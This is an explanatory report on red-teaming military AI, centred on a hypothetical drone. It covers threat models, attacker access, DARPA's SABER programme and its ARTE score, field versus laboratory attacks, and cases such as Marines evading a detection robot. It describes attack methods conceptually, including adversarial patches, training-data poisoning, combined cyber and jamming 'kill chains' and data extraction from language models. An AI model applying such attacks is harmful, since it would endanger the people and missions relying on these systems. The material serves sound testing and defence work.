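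Intelligence can also become outdated between the report and the trial. If two years pass and the enemy changes its methods every two months, the drone will face an opponent a dozen changes out of date. Manual 5000.101 requires the test strategy to list the measures that testers will have to re-evaluate as the threat changes, but that helps only if someone also updates the threat used in the test. The requirements process that programmes depend on can change too. The Pentagon replaced its joint process in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

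The opponent in a test can be too weak even when the intelligence behind it is recent. Analysts report what they have seen the enemy do, and the enemy has not yet faced the new drone, so their reports cannot describe how the enemy will respond. The programme office also wants the drone to pass, and testers can represent only the equipment they can get. All three factors tend to make the opponent easier to beat. One remedy is to have an organisation outside the programme approve the threat model. Another is to give the red team time to invent a response, using intelligence to limit the team's resources but not its ideas.

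Opponents can also learn from the buyer. The guidebook warns that invitations to tender for AI systems can reveal sensitive requirements and gaps in current capabilities, and it suggests keeping such details out of public documents. A cautious planner will assume that the enemy has read whatever the programme has published.

### Attacker access

Attacker access is how much of the system the opponent can see or touch. An enemy with a spy at the developer might have the model's parameters, code and training images. One who has captured a working drone could run bench tests to see which coverings fool it. Observers on the ground could only note which vehicles the drones attack or leave alone, and an enemy meeting the drone for the first time might know only what is public.

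Testers with full access find more faults on the same budget. A patch of 50 by 50 colour pixels has 7,500 values. A program that has the model's parameters can calculate in one pass how the model's score responds to each value. There are shortcuts for someone who can only submit pictures and read the scores, but measuring this value by value would take thousands of trials, and on a test range each trial is a flight. A team with full access can also read the list of training pictures and notice in an afternoon that none shows a tank under a net. Nasr and colleagues' automated search also beat a language-model defence more often when it had full details.

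Testing with realistic access gives a better idea than full access of what an enemy could do. A pattern that fools the model on a clean image may stop working once there is mud on the turret and the camera is shaking. After a full-access test, engineers can spend months correcting a fault that no crew could have exploited, and commanders may dismiss the whole report because no enemy has the model's parameters. Full access also means giving the design files to more people, any of whom could leak them.

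An enemy with full access can do everything that an enemy with only a captured drone can do, so the worst failure rate it could cause is at least as high. But a red team finds only some of the possible attacks. If a team with full access makes the drone fail in 60 per cent of runs, a real enemy might cause failures in only 5 per cent if the team's attacks do not work outdoors, or in 70 per cent if it uses an attack the team missed. Tests with full access and tests with only a captured drone cannot replace each other, so many programmes need both.

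The full-access test should normally come first, on the model and its software, while changes are still easy to make. The realistic test follows on the complete drone with its operators. A different team should run it, because testers who have read the design files can't set that knowledge aside. Testers can then repeat the strongest full-access attacks in the field to see which still work, and the developer should first fix the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

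A programme that can afford only one team can reverse the order within a single event, starting the team with what an enemy battalion would know and giving it the files after a week. This also shows how much the extra information helped. If there is money for only one kind of test, the choice depends on where the system will be. Drones crash behind enemy lines, so the enemy will eventually learn how they work, and it is safer to assume full access. The case for that assumption is weaker for software on a server inside a guarded headquarters.

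Testers get full access only if the contract provides for it. Manual 5000.101 tells test organisations to help write contracts that cover the developer's computing environment, training data, model architecture, trained parameters and training methods. The Department of War's cyber manual adds entry to the contractor's sites, use of its laboratories and simulations, and, where applicable, the source code. Some programmes lack these rights. The guidebook describes systems whose AI model the government cannot query separately, let alone examine. In such a programme, an enemy engineer examining a captured drone might learn more about its model than the government's testers can. The guidebook advises testing the whole system for the failures that machine learning is prone to, and using simulation for red-teaming.

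### A one-page threat model for the drone

The entries below are invented, but a real plan would need to be about this specific.

| | Most likely opponent | Most dangerous opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Who | An armoured battalion that has faced the drones for a month | The same battalion, with help from a national laboratory |
| Aim | Get at least three of ten vehicles to the bridge | The same, and provoke attacks on civilian vehicles so that the company stops using the drones |
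| Knowledge | Flying hours, height and speed, and which vehicles the drones attacked | Also the type of camera and model, and the results of bench trials |
| Access | Wreckage, but no working drone | One working drone, and an informant at the firm that labels the training pictures |
| Resources | Two weeks, the crews themselves and materials found locally | Six months, ten specialists, printed coverings and electronic equipment |
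| Means | Nets, foliage, smoke, decoys, changes of route and timing | All of these, plus patterns designed against the model, poisoned training pictures, jamming and false navigation signals |
| Outside this test | Artillery and air strikes on the operators | The same, and theft of the complete design files |
| How to test | Field trial with an opposing force that chooses its own tactics | Attacks on the model with full access, then a field trial of those that work |
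| Review | Every three months, or after any reported change in enemy tactics | The same, and after any loss of a working drone |

Simulating the opponents in the two columns takes different people and budgets. An army unit with a few weeks to prepare can play the first opponent. The second needs engineers, and the poisoning test must start before training does, because testers have to put marked pictures into a copy of the data and see whether the developer's checks catch them. The second threat model excludes theft of the design files, but the test still gives the red team full access so that it can use the files to skip work that the laboratory's specialists would do over six months with the captured drone.

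Several entries, such as the six months and the ten specialists, are guesses, and the planners should mark them as such. They should also ask the red team what it could have done with twice the time. If it could have done much more, a pass depends heavily on a number that nobody has checked.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement state what the red team or opposing force may do, when it must stop, and who settles disputes. Looser rules make the trial more like war, but they also make it harder to keep people safe and repeat a result. The cyber manual requires the plan to define how freely the team may move through the system and adapt to what it finds, within safety, legal and regulatory limits. A readiness review then examines the agreement between the team and the system's owner, including the lists of permitted and forbidden targets.

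The manual calls for both cooperative and adversarial tactics. In cooperative work, attackers share what they find with the system's engineers or defenders as they go, so together they find and explain faults quickly. In adversarial work, attackers try to win, so testers can see whether anyone notices them. A single event can combine the two, often called "purple team testing", but the manual requires planners to keep the cooperative part from spoiling the adversarial part. For example, if a drone's operators examine the red team's nets in the morning, testers can learn little from the operators' results that afternoon.

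Every prohibition on the opposing force limits what the result can support. If the force may not jam because the range is close to an airport, a successful defence of the bridge applies only to an enemy who doesn't jam. The plan should record each limit and name another test, perhaps in simulation or a shielded chamber, to cover it. Planners also need to decide whether the developer may retrain the model between rounds. Retraining lets the trial show how quickly both sides adapt, while a fixed model gives a result for one version, which is what a certificate needs.

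The cyber manual forbids planners to leave out a component on the grounds that they know it will fail, and testers must run every planned test even on systems with known weaknesses. These tests are worth running even when the failure is predictable, because an enemy would probably attack such a weakness first, and only a test shows whether the operators can cope with it.

### The four data sets

Manual 5000.101 divides the data for a model into four sets.

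| Data set | Purpose | Source | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it. Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developer, with access for testers |
| Validation | The developer checks how well the model is learning and tunes its settings | The same population as the training data | Developer, with access for testers |
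| Test | Shows what the finished model can and cannot do | May be the same population again | Developer and testers share it |
| Independent test | Measures operational performance on unfamiliar data | Existing planning scenarios, with real or synthetic data | Testers only |

The independent test set, the manual's version of a held-out test set, may not contain any item from the other three sets. It must represent real operations, include both familiar and new kinds of example, and allow for false or erroneous inputs. The programme manager appoints a trusted agent, who helps the test organisations maintain the test data and keep it from the developer.

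Keeping the test pictures secret does not help much if they come from the same source as the training pictures. According to the guidebook, developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, and may reserve part of that for outside testers. A collection of 20,000 pictures would yield 2,000 to 6,000 test pictures. But if nobody photographed a tank under a net, the test set will not include one either, and poisoned pictures could end up in both the training and test sets. Collecting a separate set costs more but does not carry over the gaps in the developer's data.

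A separate test set can also differ too much from the training data. According to the guidebook, very similar test data reveals little about how the model will handle new conditions, while very different data may make it fail without revealing much. Researchers are still working on ways to measure this similarity, and measures of how well data matches the expected battlefield are generally lacking, so planners have to rely on expert judgement. Synthetic images can show enemy equipment that no one has photographed, but the model may respond to features of the simulation that real images lack.

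Under the manual, testers may enlarge the independent test set over time to cover more of the conditions the system will meet. The requirements and test plans should state how the set will grow. When the opponent adapts, the obvious additions are the attacks that worked. Suppose the red team finds 40 coverings that hide a tank. If the testers give all 40 to the developer, the next version will probably recognise them, but the testers will not know whether it can recognise new ones. If they withhold all 40, the developer cannot fix the fault. A sensible compromise is to release half and retest on the rest, keeping near-copies of the same net in the same half.

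Scores are harder to compare once the test set grows, because a newer model may score lower on a larger, harder set and still be the better model. Testers should therefore keep each dated version of the set and run both models on both versions. They also need to replace old material, because the developer learns something about the hidden pictures from each reported score.

### Measures of success

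The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and state how the programme will adapt other measures to the mission. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose contract rewards only the detection of real attacks. The developer will then train a detector that rarely misses an attack but raises so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. An enemy could exploit a drone with the same fault by setting out cheap decoys until the company ran short of weapons.

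According to the guidebook, systems that use machine learning typically need separate measurements of average and worst-case performance, often with different methods. For the average, testers can use design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a limited number of trials and estimating what happens between them. The method assumes that performance changes smoothly, so a drone that finds tanks at 400 and 600 metres should also find them at 500, but a machine learning model may fail there without warning. For the worst case, the guidebook recommends sequential red-teaming, in which each result determines the next attempt. The plan needs to reserve flying hours for red-teaming, or the average-case trials, which are easier to schedule, will use them up.

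To judge the red team's work, the testers should count its successful attacks and also record how long it needed for the first one, how many attempts it made, what it spent, and whether the operators noticed. The operators should be ordinary soldiers. The CDAO frameworks advise against assessing training on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, and an unusually skilled crew could similarly hide a weakness in the drone.

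The most important result for the infantry company is how many vehicles reach the bridge. Planners could run ten crossings in which the column follows a script and ten in which its commander chooses the tactics, with the same drones and operators and in similar weather. If an average of one vehicle gets through in the scripted crossings and five in the others, the difference is a first estimate of how much the enemy gains by adapting. Before the first crossing, the planners should set the number of vehicles they will accept reaching the bridge, while nobody yet knows which side that number will favour.

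## Running an AI red team against a complete system

Once the planners have agreed on a threat model and rules of engagement, the red team can follow the order of work already used in military computer security. US testers first run a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment on a network or a weapon's computers, then an adversarial assessment. The October 2025 edition of the cyber handbook from the Navy's operational test force lists them in that order (OPTEVFOR, 2025).

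The cooperative assessment gives testers a full picture of the system's security in operational conditions. It can also replace reconnaissance, as DOT&E (2014) noted in a policy that the office has since superseded. A test team may have two weeks to study a system that a real intruder might spend months mapping, and the engineers' help makes up some of the difference. However, testers then never learn whether anyone would have noticed the intruder's reconnaissance.

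For the vehicle-finding drone, the cooperative step could take place in a hangar. The red team would follow a picture from the camera to the model, over the radio and onto the operator's screen. At each point, the team would ask the engineers what happens if the data is wrong, and try known attacks. In the adversarial step, the team would have to get the armoured column to the bridge, and nobody would tell the drone's operators when or how an attack was coming.

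The Department of War's cyber manual requires test teams to measure a system's normal performance before they attack it, and allows them to look for signs that someone has already broken in. Their reports must cover what the defences prevented, what the system or its users detected, how they responded, and how far the lost functions recovered. These headings suit AI well because the same attack on a model can end differently depending on how the operator responds. Suppose a pattern on the turret hides the lead tank from the drone's model. An operator who notices that the model's marks have vanished and searches the raw video may still find the tank in time. If the operator trusts the empty screen instead, the company will lose the bridge.

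AI has had no equivalent routine. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for companies interested in a DARPA programme, compares the six phases of the Pentagon's cyber testing with AI testing. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, listed AI equivalents for only three phases. Testers considered what AI security might require and how an enemy might attack, and looked for faults in isolation. AI testing had no equivalent to the cooperative and adversarial assessments of a complete system. Bastian also listed what AI red teams lacked: certification guidelines, a range where they could combine physical and digital attacks, adequate tools, and tactics for using them.

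Manual 5000.101 had required counter-AI techniques in survivability testing since December 2024, and the Department of Defense (2025) later listed adversarial testing among the methods in its guidebook on autonomous systems. The capacity to do this testing already lagged behind the rules, so a programme manager could be required to test against AI attacks without having anyone qualified to carry them out.

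### What AI adds to cyber red teaming

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, and proposes extending existing cyber teams to do it. The two lead researchers work at the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. No team in the cyber papers exploited an AI component. The AI teams all did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system, analysing its weaknesses or breaking in by conventional means. Teams choose what to publish, and military teams publish little, so the division may be less sharp in practice.

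Sinha and colleagues reason that an attacker does not care which part of a system is AI and will take the easiest way in. A red team that examines only the drone's model, or only its radio and software, does not behave like an enemy. Testing the parts separately can also mislead, because secure components may combine into an insecure system, and a sound design can protect a weak component. For example, if the drone's software trusts the model's marks and uses them to steer the camera, a decoy could turn the camera away from the real column, although neither the model nor the steering code has an unusual fault.

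Other researchers want separate institutions for AI, including centres for reporting vulnerabilities and reward schemes for people who find them. They fear that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that computer security has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and that its rules of engagement, threat models and reporting procedures took decades to develop.

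Their case is convincing for the drone's software, but the cyber model has to be extended to cover the rest of the battlefield. A tank crew can try to fool the drone with a camouflage net and never touch a computer, and a cyber red team has no particular skill in camouflage. Sinha and colleagues accept that the teams need people who know AI, and a team testing a weapon would also need people who know armoured vehicles, sensors and electronic warfare.

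AI changes how a red team searches for faults as well as the mix of skills it needs. An ordinary software vulnerability often comes from one specific mistake, such as failing to check a program's input, while a model's failure may appear only in a rare situation. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing the usual tools with tests that vary the conditions at random and probe for rare failures.

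The hardest difference from software red teaming is in repairing the flaws the team finds. Engineers can often repair a software vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known repair. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade, yet Sinha and colleagues see little progress on robustness. If the red team finds a net that hides a tank from the model, the developer can train the model on pictures of that net, but the model will still tend to miss tanks under unfamiliar coverings.

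Computer security has a few problems like this. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors that engineers consider impossible to patch in general, and the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks is insecure by design but too widespread to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach to AI, and say testers should record an unpatchable weakness as a class, with each working attack as a separate entry beneath it. For the drone, the class "misses tanks under unfamiliar coverings" would stay open even after the developer had fixed the failures caused by every net the red team brought.

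The cyber manual contains a useful fallback for weaknesses that nobody can remove. While testing an enemy's techniques, the team is supposed to identify the signs that an attack leaves, so that operators and defenders can respond. The drone's operators could learn that marks flickering on and off over a single vehicle may mean a deceptive pattern, and that they should then look at the picture themselves.

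### SABER, DARPA's red-team programme

The fullest public design for attacking a complete military AI system is Bastian's programme at DARPA. The call for bids, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), divides the participants into three groups. Research contractors develop attack techniques, which one contractor combines into a shared toolkit. A government team drawn from national laboratories, research centres and other agencies plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools and measures the results. These two groups make up the AI red team. The blue teams, which own existing AI-enabled vehicles and drones, lend their systems and help run the experiments.

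DARPA asked for four kinds of attack, which it abbreviates to PACE.

| Kind of attack | What it does | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Changes the surroundings that the sensors observe | A printed patch misleads a camera despite glare |
| Adversarial AI | Uses knowledge of machine learning to create misleading inputs | The model gives a wrong label or misjudges terrain |
| Cyber | Enters the computers that store data or train and run the model | Corrupted training data weakens the model in one kind of terrain |
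| Electronic warfare | Uses emitted energy to disturb sensors or data feeds | The model receives a subtly altered picture |

A team can combine several of these kinds of attack. It might break into a computer to copy the model's parameters, use them to design a pattern, and place the pattern along a road. DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain, after the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. According to Bastian, no earlier work had combined all four kinds in this way.

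In DARPA's example of data corruption, listed in the table, the poisoned model becomes worse in a particular environment but still performs well on the ranges where testers check it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, confirms that the exercises will include poisoned data, but does not guarantee that the blue team will retrain on data that a contractor has corrupted.

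The red team may use any route into the system, provided that it does its damage through the AI. It may alter the model or its sensor data so that a vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly or launch computer attacks on the blue team's command posts. These limits keep the experiments focused on DARPA's question, since the Pentagon already tests for ordinary computer attacks. A vehicle that resists every attack in SABER could therefore still be compromised by an intruder who bypasses the AI.

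In its call for bids, DARPA said the red team would get no passwords, hidden entry points in the sensors or copy of the model's parameters in advance, and would have to obtain whatever it needed. Less than three weeks later, DARPA relaxed this rule in its answers to bidders. The red team gets general information about each system, and the experiments compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. This comparison may be more useful than the original rule because it can show how much an enemy would gain from a spy or a captured vehicle.

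In the first of two exercises, an autonomous ground vehicle has to cross terrain to a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, rotary-wing drones fly reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control, and the red team tries to make the missions fail. Each exercise takes nine months and includes week-long experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team has only existing tools in the month 1 experiment, which gives a baseline, and uses the contractors' new techniques in the other three.

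The two systems differ in ways that matter to an attacker. The ground vehicle senses its surroundings from near the ground, probably with cameras, thermal sensors, laser and radar, and follows fairly predictable paths. The drone has fewer sensors and can approach from any direction, moving freely in three dimensions, so it may never see a pattern placed beside a road. Bastian concludes in the slides that tactics which cover both should carry over to new battlefield systems. Two platforms are limited evidence for that, especially as the programme excludes generative AI and assumes for planning purposes that the machines do not cooperate in swarms.

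The red team in SABER adapts by learning from each assessment and using the months between experiments to prepare new attacks. The blue team is not asked to adapt in return. DARPA will share feedback with the systems' owners, but it has put improving the systems' robustness outside the programme and ruled out back-and-forth between the teams during experiments. SABER will therefore show how far attackers can get against a system whose owners are not trying to respond, whereas an army at war usually would, though perhaps slowly.

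Three contractors are publicly known. BAE Systems won $3.9 million, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4.7 million, and DARPA received 51 bids, according to *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had $4 million to develop physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company and take part in field tests. The public notices do not identify the builder of the shared toolkit.

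These sums total about $12.6 million for two years of work, but they are a poor guide to what a red team costs an ordinary programme. The award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) justifies paying BAE Systems its actual costs on the grounds that there is little or no historical data for estimating the effort.

DARPA told bidders to expect work to start in early November 2025, but the BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin contracts run from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the published timetable counts from February, preparation lasted until May and the ground exercise began in June 2026, with experiments in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027. Work on drones would follow from March to November 2027. The contract records and company announcements contain no results. Much of the work is classified Secret,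 and DARPA must approve any publication, so the public may see only summaries even after the programme ends.

### How SABER scores its attackers

DARPA measures the red team with a single number, AI red team effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (wP·P + wT·T + wC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 10 under attack, P is 0.5. T is the time the red team needs to create and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA scales both to run from 0 to 1. The weights wP, wT and wC express how much each matters and add up to 1. Because the weighted sum is in the denominator, a lower P, T or C gives a higher score.

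The scores below use invented attacks and two invented sets of weights, listed in the order performance, time, cost.

| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE with 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | ARTE with 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and cheap | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.78 | 2.33 |
| More damaging but slow | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Slow and expensive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.72 |
| No attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

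With the first set of weights, the quick attack scores higher than the more damaging one because it takes far less time and money, a reasonable preference for a commander who needs an effect by tomorrow. With the second set, the more damaging attack scores higher. Oddly, under the first set, doing nothing also scores better than a slow, expensive attack that halves the vehicle's speed. DARPA allows the weights to change between the two exercises according to how the military would use each system, and will decide how to scale time and cost after seeing the baseline results. Scores from the vehicle and drone exercises will therefore not be comparable.

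In each exercise, DARPA expects the score to rise above the baseline by 10 per cent in month 3, 20 per cent in month 6 and 40 per cent in month 9. The red team can meet these targets without doing more damage. For example, a baseline attack with P at 0.5, T at 0.9 and C at 0.6 scores 1.67 with the first set of weights. If the team cuts T to 0.4 and C to 0.24, the score rises by 40 per cent to 2.34, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than it did in month 1. This is real progress for an attacker, because lower T and C make an attack easier for an enemy to repeat, but the 40 per cent rise does not measure added harm.

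The score measures the red team's performance and does not certify the system. DARPA has set no value at which a vehicle passes or fails, and a low score could mean either a robust vehicle or a weak red team. Bastian's slides offer 1/ARTE as a stand-in for operational security risk, but 1/ARTE is just the weighted sum in ARTE's denominator. It falls as the attacks improve, so a low value would mean a vulnerable system. Part of the sum also reflects the attackers' budget. To judge the risk to a mission, a tester would do better to use P alone and note the time, money and access the red team had.

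Averages also hide the kind of failure. A vehicle that creeps along at half speed could have the same average speed as one that drives normally until it tips into a ditch, but the difference would matter a great deal to a commander. The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone noticed the attack. DARPA plans to experiment with how stealthy the attacks are, and its red team has to affect the decisions of a person supervising the machine as well as the machine itself. Those results would be more informative about a mission than the score is.

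### Laboratory attacks and field conditions

DARPA created SABER mainly because laboratory experiments overstate what an attacker can do. Researchers have typically assumed that the attacker has the model's parameters and controls its input exactly, often for one picture at a time, without considering how anyone would obtain the parameters or deliver the altered input. On a battlefield, the light and weather change, the camera and the target move, the sensor processes the picture before the model receives it, and a printed pattern may reflect the sun. In its call for bids, DARPA describes the laboratory results as a large upper bound on the effect of attacks, and calls it an open question whether attacks reach that bound in practice.

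An attack could succeed much less often in the field than on clean pictures, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a pattern fools the drone's model in 95 per cent of clean pictures. In the field, it comes into view on 80 per cent of flights, the light is good enough for it to work on 70 per cent of those, and it fools the model in enough consecutive frames 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying the four rates gives a successful attack on about 32 per cent of flights.

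But "upper bound" fits a single attack better than a whole system. An enemy with three independent attacks of this strength would succeed with at least one of them about two times in three. Laboratory studies of a model also omit attacks on the rest of the system. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that assessment had been "overly focused on the model", and listed the environment, the sensors, the data pipeline and the communication links as other targets. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he added that researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks. Laboratory work may therefore understate the overall danger to the drone, even if it exaggerates the danger from one pattern.

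There is little field evidence on either side. Bastian's slides cite a civilian experiment from 2017, in which Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign to mislead a model that classified road signs. The stickers worked in every laboratory image and in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. They were only slightly less effective on the road, but the researchers had full access to the model, and the car approached a stationary sign along a road. A drone that can arrive from any angle, at different heights and in poor light is harder to mislead.

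DARPA states on its programme page that such attacks on military systems "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". An agency seeking support for a research programme has some reason to stress how little anyone knows, and classified trials may exist. Still, nobody has shown publicly whether deceptive patterns or poisoned data can defeat a fielded weapon.

Ordinary electronic warfare has a much clearer record, and it is one reason drones carry more AI. Bastian's slides describe work to let a drone finish its mission when jamming cuts off the human operator. If that work succeeds, jamming becomes less useful to the enemy, and misleading the AI becomes more attractive. The lack of attacks on AI so far may be partly because few weapons have depended on it enough to make attacking it worth the effort.

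### How red teams go wrong

A red team can follow a sound procedure and still give a false picture of the system. The public evidence on this comes mainly from the safeguards in the military manuals and from Sinha and colleagues' criticism of published AI red teaming, much of which tested commercial language models. It does not show how often military teams make such mistakes.

The most common criticism of AI red teams is that their scope is too narrow. According to Sinha and colleagues, they often attack only the model, leave their threat model implicit and overlook easier ways to reach the same result. They may then report a small gain in attack success without asking what it would let an enemy do. For the drone, a team could spend a month improving a pattern that hides a tank, even though the column could avoid being seen by waiting for the drone's batteries to run down. Even if other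 tests cover the attacks that one test excludes, someone should test combinations of attacks, because separate cyber and AI tests can both miss an attack that uses both methods. The cyber manual requires testers to assess the effect of exploiting several weaknesses at the same time.

Owners also put components off limits, sometimes for good reasons. The part may be dangerous to disturb, there may be only one prototype, other units may share the network, or the contractor may refuse access to its software. An enemy will not respect these limits, and the mission often depends on the protected part. The cyber manual tells programme managers to budget for test equipment that the team can destroy or restore, and to provide simulated copies of the system. For the drone, a handful of spare airframes would let the team attack the flight computer without risking the few aircraft that soldiers need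 for training.

When nobody can carry out an attack safely, the referee may issue a white card, a ruling that the attack has succeeded, and the exercise continues from there. The operators then practice coping with the effect, but the test provides no evidence that an enemy could achieve it. The manual requires reports to disclose white cards. Readers should check for them, because a dramatic result may depend on a success that the referee granted and a real attacker would have had to achieve.

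A weak red team is hard to spot because a team that lacks skill, time or tools produces the same clean report as a strong team facing a robust system. Sinha and colleagues found that most AI red teaming tools are research code that is not regularly maintained, and that they ignore much of the software around the model. The cyber manual does not require a certified red team for developmental testing on closed ranges, which makes early tests easier to arrange but leaves the programme responsible for the team's quality.

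Testers can check how much a red team is likely to have missed. An independent group can plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of the system before the event. If the red team finds only two of them, its failure to report other faults is very weak evidence that there are none. Testers can also use two teams working separately. Suppose one finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's weaknesses, so its 15 findings are probably about a quarter of the total, which suggests 60 weaknesses. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. This method, borrowed from biologists who estimate animal populations, assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher.

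Finally, the weaknesses a red team finds may go unfixed because the programme has run out of money or the contractor disputes that an attack is realistic. The cyber manual addresses this by making the programme manager responsible for funding repairs and retests as well as the attacks. The manager must enter every cyber deficiency in a tracking database, and track findings that the programme decides not to treat as deficiencies. Engineers must finish repairs in time for testers to verify them before the final review that clears a system for operational testing. Testers must also check that a repair has not created another weakness.

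These rules assume that a repair exists. Retraining on the red team's nets would close the database entry but leave the drone vulnerable to unfamiliar coverings. If testers track the whole class, as Sinha and colleagues recommend, the programme has to decide what to do about a weakness that will remain. It could add a thermal camera, which a visual pattern may not fool, or require operators to search the raw video near the bridge. It could also accept the risk, but then the commander who will use the drones needs to know about it.

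Findings also have to reach other programmes. Sinha and colleagues describe a weakness that let attackers extract training data from language models. Researchers disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. The same could happen with two military drones that use the same commercial vision model, and secrecy makes it more likely. A red team may have good reason to classify an attack that works against a fielded weapon, but the engineers on the next drone will keep building in the same weakness until someone with the right clearance tells them about it.

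## Live opposing forces, flight trials and wargames

A red team attacks the parts of a system that its members know how to attack. A commander who plays the enemy will use anything that helps complete the mission, whether or not it involves the AI. In the trial at the bridge, the column's commander might send three lorries up the north road with their headlights on, wait until the company has used up its drones on them, and cross from the south in the dark. The attack would have worked by misleading the operators about where to look, and nobody would have found that weakness by examining the model or the radio.

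Human opponents can also surprise a crew, but testers can measure the crew's response to a particular surprise only once. Operators who have seen a trick will watch for it the next night, so a second run measures how well they learned from the first. Testing first encounters therefore requires new operators for each run, which is one reason these trials are expensive.

### Marines against a detection robot

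Soldiers can defeat an AI system without knowing how it works. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, tells the best-known example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* adds an interview with Scharre. The story comes from Phil Root, a DARPA official. For its Squad X programme, DARPA wanted a robot that could warn a squad when people were approaching through a town. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, Root set up a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

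The AI detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. The AI had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these Marines looked like a walking person.

This is a second-hand account of one day, and it does not include how often the robot detected people who walked up normally that day. Nobody reported a later round in which the Marines or the engineers could respond to what had happened, although the Marines had already spent six days around the robot. The game also tested the detector without the squad it was meant to protect, and a human sentry would probably have noticed Marines giggling inside a box. Scharre warned that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023.

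### The freedom an opposing force needs

The US Army keeps a resident opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, at its National Training Center in the California desert. Visiting brigades fight it for days at a time with lasers instead of live ammunition, and instruments record who hit whom. The regiment fights on the same ground all year, so it usually knows the terrain and the mistakes visitors make there better than the visitors do. Aggressor squadrons do a similar job in the air. Those at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada fly F-16s and, since 2022, F-35s, and imitate the tactics of foreign air forces.

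These units exist mainly to train the visitors. A trainer may ease off so that a struggling brigade can practise its next task, and an aggressor pilot is supposed to fight as a particular foreign pilot would. Testers instead need an opponent that changes its tactics, because a real enemy will depart from its usual ones once a new weapon makes them dangerous.

The result is meaningful only if the opposing force has an aim it can achieve, such as getting three vehicles over the bridge, and is allowed to achieve it. Its commander must be able to choose the route, timing and means within the threat model, and keep the plan secret from the company. Between rounds, the force needs time to work out what happened, with at least the information a real enemy would have, such as which vehicles the drones attacked. The referees must also let inconvenient results stand.

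An opposing force that lacks one of these freedoms can still look active, because its vehicles manoeuvre and shoot. If the test record shows a column failing nine times with the same approach and then trying it again, someone has probably taken away one of its choices.

### Dogfights, simulated and real

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to see whether AI could learn to fight another aircraft at close range. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulation and ran the event. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, each developed a program to fly a simulated F-16. In the final, a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. Heron's program then fought a human F-16 pilot, call sign Banger,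 who wore a virtual reality headset. He was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

Banger and Heron's program fought five times with guns only, from neutral starting positions at different altitudes, and the program won every time. Banger learned between rounds. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, he began by the book, then tried to work out the program's methods, and survived longer in each round without ever hitting it. In the last fight, he got through the early head-on passes by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane of the turn. Five fights were too few to show how much further he could have improved. A pilot with a 40 per cent chance of winning each fight would lose all five about 8 per cent of the time. Heron's program could be beaten, since Lockheed Martin's had won four of their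 20 fights.

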